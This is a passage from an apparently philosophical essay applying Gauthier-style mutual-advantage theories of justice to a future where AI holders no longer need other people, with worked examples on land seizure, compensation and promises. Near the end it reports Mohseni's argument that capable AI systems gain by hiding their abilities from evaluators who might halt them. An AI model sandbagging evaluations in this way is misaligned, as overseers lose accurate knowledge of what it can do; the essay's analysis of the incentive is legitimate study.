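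They think trade would remain useful for longer than many people expect, partly because of comparative advantage. But in a passage Mohseni quotes, they exclude the most capable systems from this claim, which "may simply not need anything from humans". The same limit applies when the stronger party is a group of AI holders. Contracts can make people who need each other more trustworthy, as Gauthier hoped constrained maximization would, but they cannot give either side a reason to want what the other offers.

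Thompson argues that people might avoid the worst treatment even when nobody can punish a far stronger AI. They could move to the territory of a rival that took less from them. Or the AI could benefit from what they produce later. Suppose it can seize 10 units now, after which discouraged people produce only 1 unit a year for it to take. If it takes only 6, they will go on producing enough for it to take 6 every year. In Thompson's formula, restraint benefits the AI more if it values next year's output at least 44 per cent as much as this year's. People can also refuse to produce a surplus unless the AI pays in advance, because it cannot seize goods they have not yet made.

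These are good reasons to doubt that superior strength always leads to plunder, but the weaker side's life may still be grim. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning could produce a "rational slave-owner" who feeds, heals and educates slaves only to get more work from them, much like the strong party in Buchanan's slave contract. All three arguments also depend on people producing something the stronger side wants. If AI holders want only the land people live on, they lose no future income by taking all of it. Competition between AI holders has a similar limit. Mohseni finds that rival bidders will raise people's share only as far as 1 − *θ*, which falls to zero as the bidders stop depending on people.

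### Growth and the possibility of being left alone

With growth, people might need so small a share of resources that AI holders would hardly notice giving it up. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, people would need only 1 per cent of them to live as well as before. Even a small contribution could then be enough. At a *θ* of 0.95, AI holders would give up as much as 5 per cent, five times what people need.

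Mohseni accepts that growth makes people easier to satisfy but says it gives an indifferent party no reason to satisfy them. If that party is fully independent of them and has no resistance to fear, it loses by giving up anything at all. People also need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. Still, growth reduces how much AI holders must care about people's welfare. If the productivity of resources in people's hands rises as fast as that of the AI holders' own, the weight AI holders must give to people's welfare stays at nearly half instead of approaching 1.

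This objection seems stronger when the other side is human. People in the experiments usually gave something to those who had no power over them, and few AI holders would be wholly indifferent to mass poverty if they could end it with 1 per cent of their resources. But the objection relies on the AI holders' kindness, and everyone else would still have no bargaining power.

A party that needs nothing from other people may leave them alone. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni also discusses, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. If AI holders took nothing from other people, those people could go on farming, building and trading with one another, and would be no poorer than before AI. Mohseni agrees, and distinguishes the claim that mutual benefit ends from the claim that people become worse off.

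People become worse off if the stronger party wants the same resources they do. AI holders can get these resources without violence by outbidding others for land, energy and materials. An owner who sells them her farm at least gets the price, but a tenant whose landlord sells the building gets nothing, and if nobody wants her labour she cannot pay a higher rent elsewhere. Gauthier's proviso would not protect her home, just as it did not protect Dora's spring. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to do less damage, but that works only if they own something it wants.

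### Laws that outlast leverage

People may not need personal leverage if they have votes, property rights and courts. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all sides accept matters most, and that under it humans could live on income from what they own. Someone with shares in AI companies would not need a wage, though this helps only people who have shares.

Mohseni replies that institutions protecting weak people by imposing losses on their attackers are a source of *γ*, so they work only while those losses are large enough relative to what the stronger side can produce. Mohseni also argues that if laws still bind after everyone else has lost their leverage, someone must be enforcing them, and the outcome depends on how much the enforcer cares about the people the laws protect.

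The second reply needs some qualification. In an ordinary state, judges, officials and police officers often enforce laws that protect people they care nothing about, because each expects the others to punish a refusal. Vanderschraaf's providers feed Dora for the same reason. Such a system can last a long time even if no powerful person is kind. It is much less secure if a few AI holders can replace all these people with systems that obey the holders, who can then change the rules without losing anyone's cooperation.

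The best time to settle the terms is therefore while AI holders still need other people. In a two-stage version of the model, people can stop the development of more independent AI after the first stage, and will do so if they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off, even when both sides could gain from continuing. AI holders could avoid this loss by binding themselves to a fair division later, but, as with Buchanan's islanders, such a promise is hard to enforce once the party that made it has grown stronger. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on human labour, chips and power, and creating binding commitments while people can still halt the transition. Once AI holders can manage without them, people will be in a weak position to negotiate those commitments.

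## Whether the theory would permit treating dispensable people as outside justice

If AI holders stopped needing most other people and had nothing to fear from them, they would have no selfish reason to treat them well. Whether they would act unjustly by treating them badly is a further question. A short argument suggests that a mutual-advantage theorist has to say they would not:

1. People owe justice only to those whose compliance with its rules benefits them.
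2. AI holders would gain nothing from the compliance of dispensable people.
3. Therefore, AI holders would owe dispensable people no justice.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. Gauthier relied on something like the first premise in 1986, when he left disabled people and the unborn outside his morality. Mohseni describes conditions that would make the second true, where the stronger side can produce as much without other people as with them and nobody can hurt it. Neither draws the conclusion about AI holders, which is an inference from their combined work.

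Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take a similar step for AI systems that would be persons because they could understand justice and form their own idea of a good life. Such a system could copy itself easily, last indefinitely, and live on computing power and energy instead of food. It might have no need to cooperate with human beings, in which case "the argument for entering into the terms of cooperation may not hold". Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city. AI holders are mortal and cannot copy themselves, but they might need other people just as little if AI systems fed, healed and defended them.

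Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that persons have valid claims on one another because of what they are, so they would reject the first premise and do not conclude that such powerful beings would owe nothing to anyone. They also borrow the philosopher G. A. Cohen's idea that principles that depend on facts rest on deeper principles that do not. A worker replaced by a machine keeps the same basic claims under Barry's deeper principle, which is human equality, but she may lose them along with her usefulness if the deeper principle is mutual advantage, as it is for a mutual-advantage theorist.

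The word "nothing" in the second premise is important. Complying with justice includes leaving other people's property alone. If AI holders owe dispensable people no justice, dispensable people owe them none either, and would do them no injustice by cutting their cables. If such sabotage can hurt the holders, they have a reason to offer terms, so the theory gives dispensable people something, though perhaps very little.

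### A region without work

Suppose a firm's AI now does all the paid work in a region. Before AI, the firm's owners made 40 units of goods a year. The residents earned 30 units in wages and grew another 30 on their own farms. Now the owners make 200 units without the residents' help, and the residents have only their farms.

The owners want the farmland and its water for a data centre, which would bring them another 40 units a year. The residents would have to move to poorer land, where they could grow only 5. If they refused, the owners could use security robots to remove them, at a cost of 2 units a year.

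| | Owners | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 40 | 60 |
| **The owners leave the residents alone** | 200 | 30 |
| **The owners replace the lost wages** | 170 | 60 |
| **The owners seize the land** | 238 | 5 |

On Gauthier's 1986 theory, the residents get no share of the owners' 200 units. The owners make 200 alone and the residents grow 30 alone. Together they would still produce 230, so they have no cooperative surplus to divide.

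The residents have land that the owners want, and they could sell that land if it were securely theirs. They would need 25 units a year to make up for moving, and the land is worth 40 to the owners. Splitting the remaining 15 equally would leave the owners with 207.5 and the residents with 37.5, but the owners can get 238 by seizing the land. The Lockean proviso would probably not protect the residents' land, just as it did not protect Dora's spring, and owners who expect no benefit from cooperation have no reason to observe it.

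James Buchanan would expect the owners to reopen whatever agreement now protects the farms. If the residents left peacefully, the owners would save the 2 units they would otherwise spend on force. An equal split of this saving gives the owners 239 and the residents 6. The residents are in effect paid not to resist, and they will be paid less as security robots become cheaper. Courts might protect the farms for some years, but on Buchanan's account not indefinitely.

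Vanderschraaf's selfish providers feed helpless people because they expect to be helpless themselves at times. The owners do not, since their machines will look after them when they are ill or old. An owner who thought she was likely enough to lose her firm to a rival would want a rule that protected people with nothing to offer. But she would do better under a rule that protected only former owners, just as Vanderschraaf's players would do better by sharing with everyone except Dora.

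Barry's theory forbids the owners to seize the land. The residents could reasonably reject an arrangement that left them with 5 units so that people who already had 200 could have more. They could also reject one that let them keep 30 units but gave them nothing more, if 30 did not cover food, housing and health care. Owners who replaced the lost wages would still have 170 units, more than four times what they had before AI, so it is hard to see how they could reasonably object to doing so. An owner who seized the land anyway would be acting unjustly, but if he had no wish to justify himself to others, the theory would give him no motive to stop.

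### Unemployment that never ends

By 2016, Gauthier held that everyone has a right to a productive role in society, and that people whom others do better without are owed limited compensation. His argument at first seems to help the residents a great deal. Suppose that a law restricting machines would keep them in their old jobs, giving the owners 80 units and the residents 60. Without the law, the owners get 200 and the residents 30. The owners could then pay the residents 30 units to make up their loss and still keep 170. They could pay up to 120 before they were worse off than under the law. The owners can afford more compensation as the AI produces more.

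The argument is harder to apply if nobody will ever need the residents' work again. In Gauthier's theory, people are compensated for losing a productive role. Edith had such a role to lose, because her neighbours could run a farm where her work added 3 sacks to the harvest. But if AI does every job at least as well and as cheaply, a resident who goes back to work adds nothing. The owners can say that her old job is productive only because the law keeps a machine from doing it, so they deprive her of nothing by leaving her out.

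The residents can reply, as Allen Buchanan would, that someone chose the scheme in which they are useless. This is a good reply, but it works only if the choice of a scheme must be fair to everyone it affects. If advantage is the only test, the owners will choose the scheme that gives them 200.

Permanent unemployment also removes a selfish reason for paying. An employer may support workers through a bad year because she will want them back, healthy and on good terms with her, when business improves. These owners will never want the residents back. The payments become harder to calculate over time, too. A child born forty years later has the same right to a role as her grandparents, but someone would have to work out what she might have earned in an economy that disappeared before her birth.

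Gauthier's hypothetical insurance would require much more here than it did for disability, where ninety-nine people supported one. Suppose that one person in a hundred controls the AI and the other ninety-nine cannot earn a living. If each of them needs 3 sacks a year, the holder must provide 297, which she could do if her AI produced 1,000. People who did not know which of the hundred they would be would surely buy the insurance, because each would have a 99 per cent chance of needing it. But the holder, like Agnes, knows that she does not need it, so she would accept it only if she already held moral views that favoured it.

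### No limit on bad treatment

Gauthier's 1986 theory ties people's moral standing too closely to their power. It sets no limit on how badly the strong may treat people who are weak enough, unless someone powerful loves them. In the example, the owners gain 38 units by seizing the land. If they gained only 1 and the residents starved, the owners would still have no reason to stop under the theory, because the residents' losses count only if they become the owners' losses too.

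Being slightly useful gives little protection. Suppose one resident's pump repairs are worth 1 unit a year to the owners, and the ground under her house is worth 2. If they evict her, they lose the repairs but still gain overall.

A defender could argue that the theory just doesn't address the treatment of such people, and that failing to prohibit cruelty is different from permitting it. Hume could argue this because his account of morality includes more than justice, but Gauthier in 1986 had no other part of morality with which to condemn the owners.

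AI could also weaken the protection of people whom the holders still need. In Gauthier's theory, if half of a population are constrained maximizers, they do better than cheats only if their chance of successful cooperation is more than three times their chance of falling for a cheat. Suppose that these chances are 90 per cent and 20 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. If AI helped cheats to write more convincing promises and the second chance rose to 40 per cent, the ratio would fall to 2.25, and cheats would do better. AI might equally help people to detect lies. But if the holders have the best systems, the holders will probably be better at judging other people's intentions than others are at judging theirs.

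### Whether holders would still need someone

A seller benefits from a customer because of what the customer gives in return, and the residents have little to give. The owners would therefore have little need for their custom, even though people often say that firms will always need customers. If the owners taxed themselves to give the residents spending money and then sold them bread, the owners would be paying for the bread themselves. They might do this out of kindness, but they would not gain from it.

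AI holders may have a better reason to restrain themselves if there are several of them. Each wants the others to respect her property, and any except the strongest could one day become dispensable to the rest. A general rule against robbing the weak would therefore protect her as well as the residents, and it would be easier to apply than a rule that depended on judging who was still useful in each case. This is probably the best selfish argument for including everyone. But a small group of holders could easily agree to protect one another by name, as allies in a war do, and seize everyone else's land.

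Kind holders may also lose ground to unkind ones. Mohseni considers a population of AI systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Some leave a share of their resources to people, and others keep everything. The selfish systems spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the others give away. The same reasoning applies to firms that grow by reinvesting. Suppose generous firms give away 30 per cent of their resources, while regulators catch half of the firms that give nothing and take 40 per cent of the resources of those they catch. The expected penalty is 20 per cent, so the selfish firms grow faster.

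If the firms police one another, things can suddenly get worse. Suppose the expected penalty is 40 per cent when almost every firm is generous, and falls in proportion to the share of selfish firms, which don't report one another. Once more than a quarter of firms are selfish, the penalty drops below 30 per cent and selfish firms take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Here that means a regulator independent of the firms, which will be difficult to achieve if the firms control the systems the regulator uses.

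Very unequal partners sometimes stay together for a long time. Mohseni gives the example of mitochondria, which live inside the cells of other organisms and have lost most of their genes to these hosts. The hosts keep mitochondria because they still need what mitochondria do. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way of doing that work, and then lost its mitochondrion. Domesticated animals survive instead because people control how they breed. AI holders might similarly keep other people fed and comfortable, but on terms that only the holders could change.

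### Claims based on past work

Current AI systems learned from text, pictures and code that millions of people produced, and the residents may have built the roads and power lines that the firm uses. Many people would say that these contributions give the contributors a lasting claim on what the AI makes. Gauthier argued similarly that the old have already earned their care.

Whether a no-interaction baseline supports the claim depends on how far back the comparison goes. The owners would have no AI if nobody else had ever existed, but Mohseni defines the stronger side's baseline as "a counterfactual on production, not a counterfactual on the origin of the AI". It measures what that side could make now, with the AI it already has. This is the right measure for predicting how AI holders will bargain, because nobody can withdraw work she did ten years ago. But it doesn't establish that the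 holders owe nothing for that work. To settle what they owe, a theorist has to choose a starting point for the comparison, and the bargainers will disagree about it because their interests conflict.

Even if the comparison goes all the way back, an individual's claim is hard to establish. The AI would be much the same if any one resident had never lived, so only a large group can say its work made the difference. The claim also leaves out Dora, who never worked, and children born after the AI took over, unless they can inherit their parents' share.

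Mutual-advantage theorists can deal more easily with work that people did in return for a promise. They can then ask whether the AI holders have a reason to keep the promise once they have everything they wanted from it.

### Promises that outlast leverage

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) considers a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. She will help him with his harvest if she believes that he will then help with hers. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him, he has nothing to gain from her and need not worry about his reputation. If he plans to leave without helping her and is a poor liar, she will realise what he plans and refuse to help him, and both will harvest alone.

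Gauthier thinks the farmer should compare whole courses of action. Keeping his word is rational if he expects to be better off by keeping it than if he had never given it. Exchanging help is better for him than harvesting alone, so he should stay and help his neighbour, although he would do even better by leaving at once. AI holders who no longer need anyone are in the same position as the farmer after his own harvest is in.

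Suppose the owners could not have built their AI without the residents, who agreed to help in return for 30 units a year afterwards. The owners have 170 units a year if they keep the agreement, and would still have 40 if they had never made it. On Gauthier's test they should keep paying, even though stopping would give them 200 and the residents could do nothing about it.

Such an agreement could also protect people who never had any leverage. The owners' reason to pay is what they gained by making the promise, so it holds even if the recipient can do nothing for them. They would have the same reason to keep a promise to support the residents' children, or Dora. But somebody with leverage would have had to ask for that promise.

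The test limits how much people can get. Suppose instead that the owners could have built the AI without the residents, but five years later. The residents' help then gives the owners an extra 160 units a year for five years (200 instead of 40), or 800 units in all. At 30 units a year, the owners would have paid that much after about 27 years, ignoring interest. If they promised to pay forever, keeping the promise would eventually leave them worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier calls such assurances foolish, and thinks a rational person who foresaw this could not sincerely give one. If another region would have helped just as quickly for nothing, these residents could not get a reliable promise of any payment.

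Bad luck causes a further difficulty. In another of Gauthier's examples, a man would get 5 by working alone. If he and a partner exchange help, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing, an average of 6.4. He gains on average, but if he is unlucky he will be worse off than if he had never promised, and under the test he should then break his word. His partner can foresee this, and she refuses because she would get 9 by working alone but an average of 8 by dealing with a man who keeps his word only when he is lucky.

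Gauthier proposes that people adopt a policy of keeping such promises and judge the policy as a whole. A firm that made agreements with many regions could then honour the few it regretted, as long as it still gained from the policy overall. But he adds that no policy could make it rational to carry out a threat if doing so would lose more than the whole policy had gained. The same limit presumably applies to promises. Keeping a promise to share the output of AI with everyone on earth might require a firm to give up far more than it could gain from being able to trust itself to keep its word.

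AI holders could also say that circumstances have changed. Gauthier allows that a person may reasonably change his mind if his situation turns out very different from what he expected, or if his values change, but he leaves the details for later. People negotiating with AI holders would therefore be wise to write into the agreement that it continues after AI has replaced them, so that the holders could not claim the replacement was unexpected.

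Many philosophers would deny that the owners have any reason to go on paying. They disagree with Gauthier in the same way about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning that would make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin. Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink once you have the money, and that because you know this, you cannot form the intention. Gauthier thinks you should drink, because someone who is prepared to do so ends up a million dollars richer and is ill for only a day.

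An owner who agrees with Kavka will stop paying as soon as he safely can. Gauthier also assumes that the person making the promise cannot get what he wants by lying, which may not be true of AI holders. A firm can also change hands, so the person who has to pay may not be the one who promised. Residents who do not know what sort of owner they will face in twenty years should ask for something hard to take back, such as voting shares in the firm or control of its power supply.

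### Bargaining before the leverage is gone

People whom AI has made dispensable would resemble future generations, since neither group can reward or punish the powerful, and in both cases the imbalance could be permanent. But unlike future generations, people alive today still have some leverage. An electrician, for example, can refuse to wire a data centre until its owners agree to terms.

People who refuse to help before the AI exists are in a stronger position than people who threaten revenge afterwards. Gauthier argues that it is normally irrational to carry out a threat that has failed. He imagines two farmers who maintain a lane together. The first proposes to stop, knowing that the second needs the lane and will look after it alone. The second threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails, the second farmer does better to repair the lane than to carry out the threat, which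 would leave him worse off than if he had said nothing. This reasoning led Gauthier to withdraw much of his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He still thinks that a general policy of carrying out threats can be rational if its overall effect is beneficial. A trade union's readiness to strike may be such a policy.

Residents who threatened to wreck the power grid after losing their jobs would be hard to believe, like the farmer with the lane, because they need electricity too. A threat to refuse to build the AI is credible when the people making it expect more independent AI to leave them worse off, as in Mohseni's two-stage model, because they gain by halting it.

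But they need to know when to halt, and the other side has a reason to hide this from them. Mohseni shows that if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems are not too common, every highly capable system does best to appear weaker, provided the burden of hiding is small enough. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 units to a system, and evaluators have a 30 per cent chance of catching it. It gains by hiding its abilities if the burden of doing so is less than 70 units. Even a system that cares about people may do this, so concealment is not evidence of bad intentions. A firm would have the same reason to exaggerate how much it still needed its workers.

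Some living people also have more leverage than others. The engineers who design the most advanced chips could probably get good terms today, while a shop assistant, who is already replaceable, could get very little alone. If the engineers bargain only for themselves, the shop assistant will be no better protected than someone born in 2300. But she can vote and join others in demanding terms for everyone, which people not yet born cannot do.

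The children of dispensable people would be worse off than their parents, because they would be born too late to bargain, when the powerful already had no use for them. On grounds of mutual advantage, they could rely only on promises their parents had obtained for them while AI holders still needed the parents' help.
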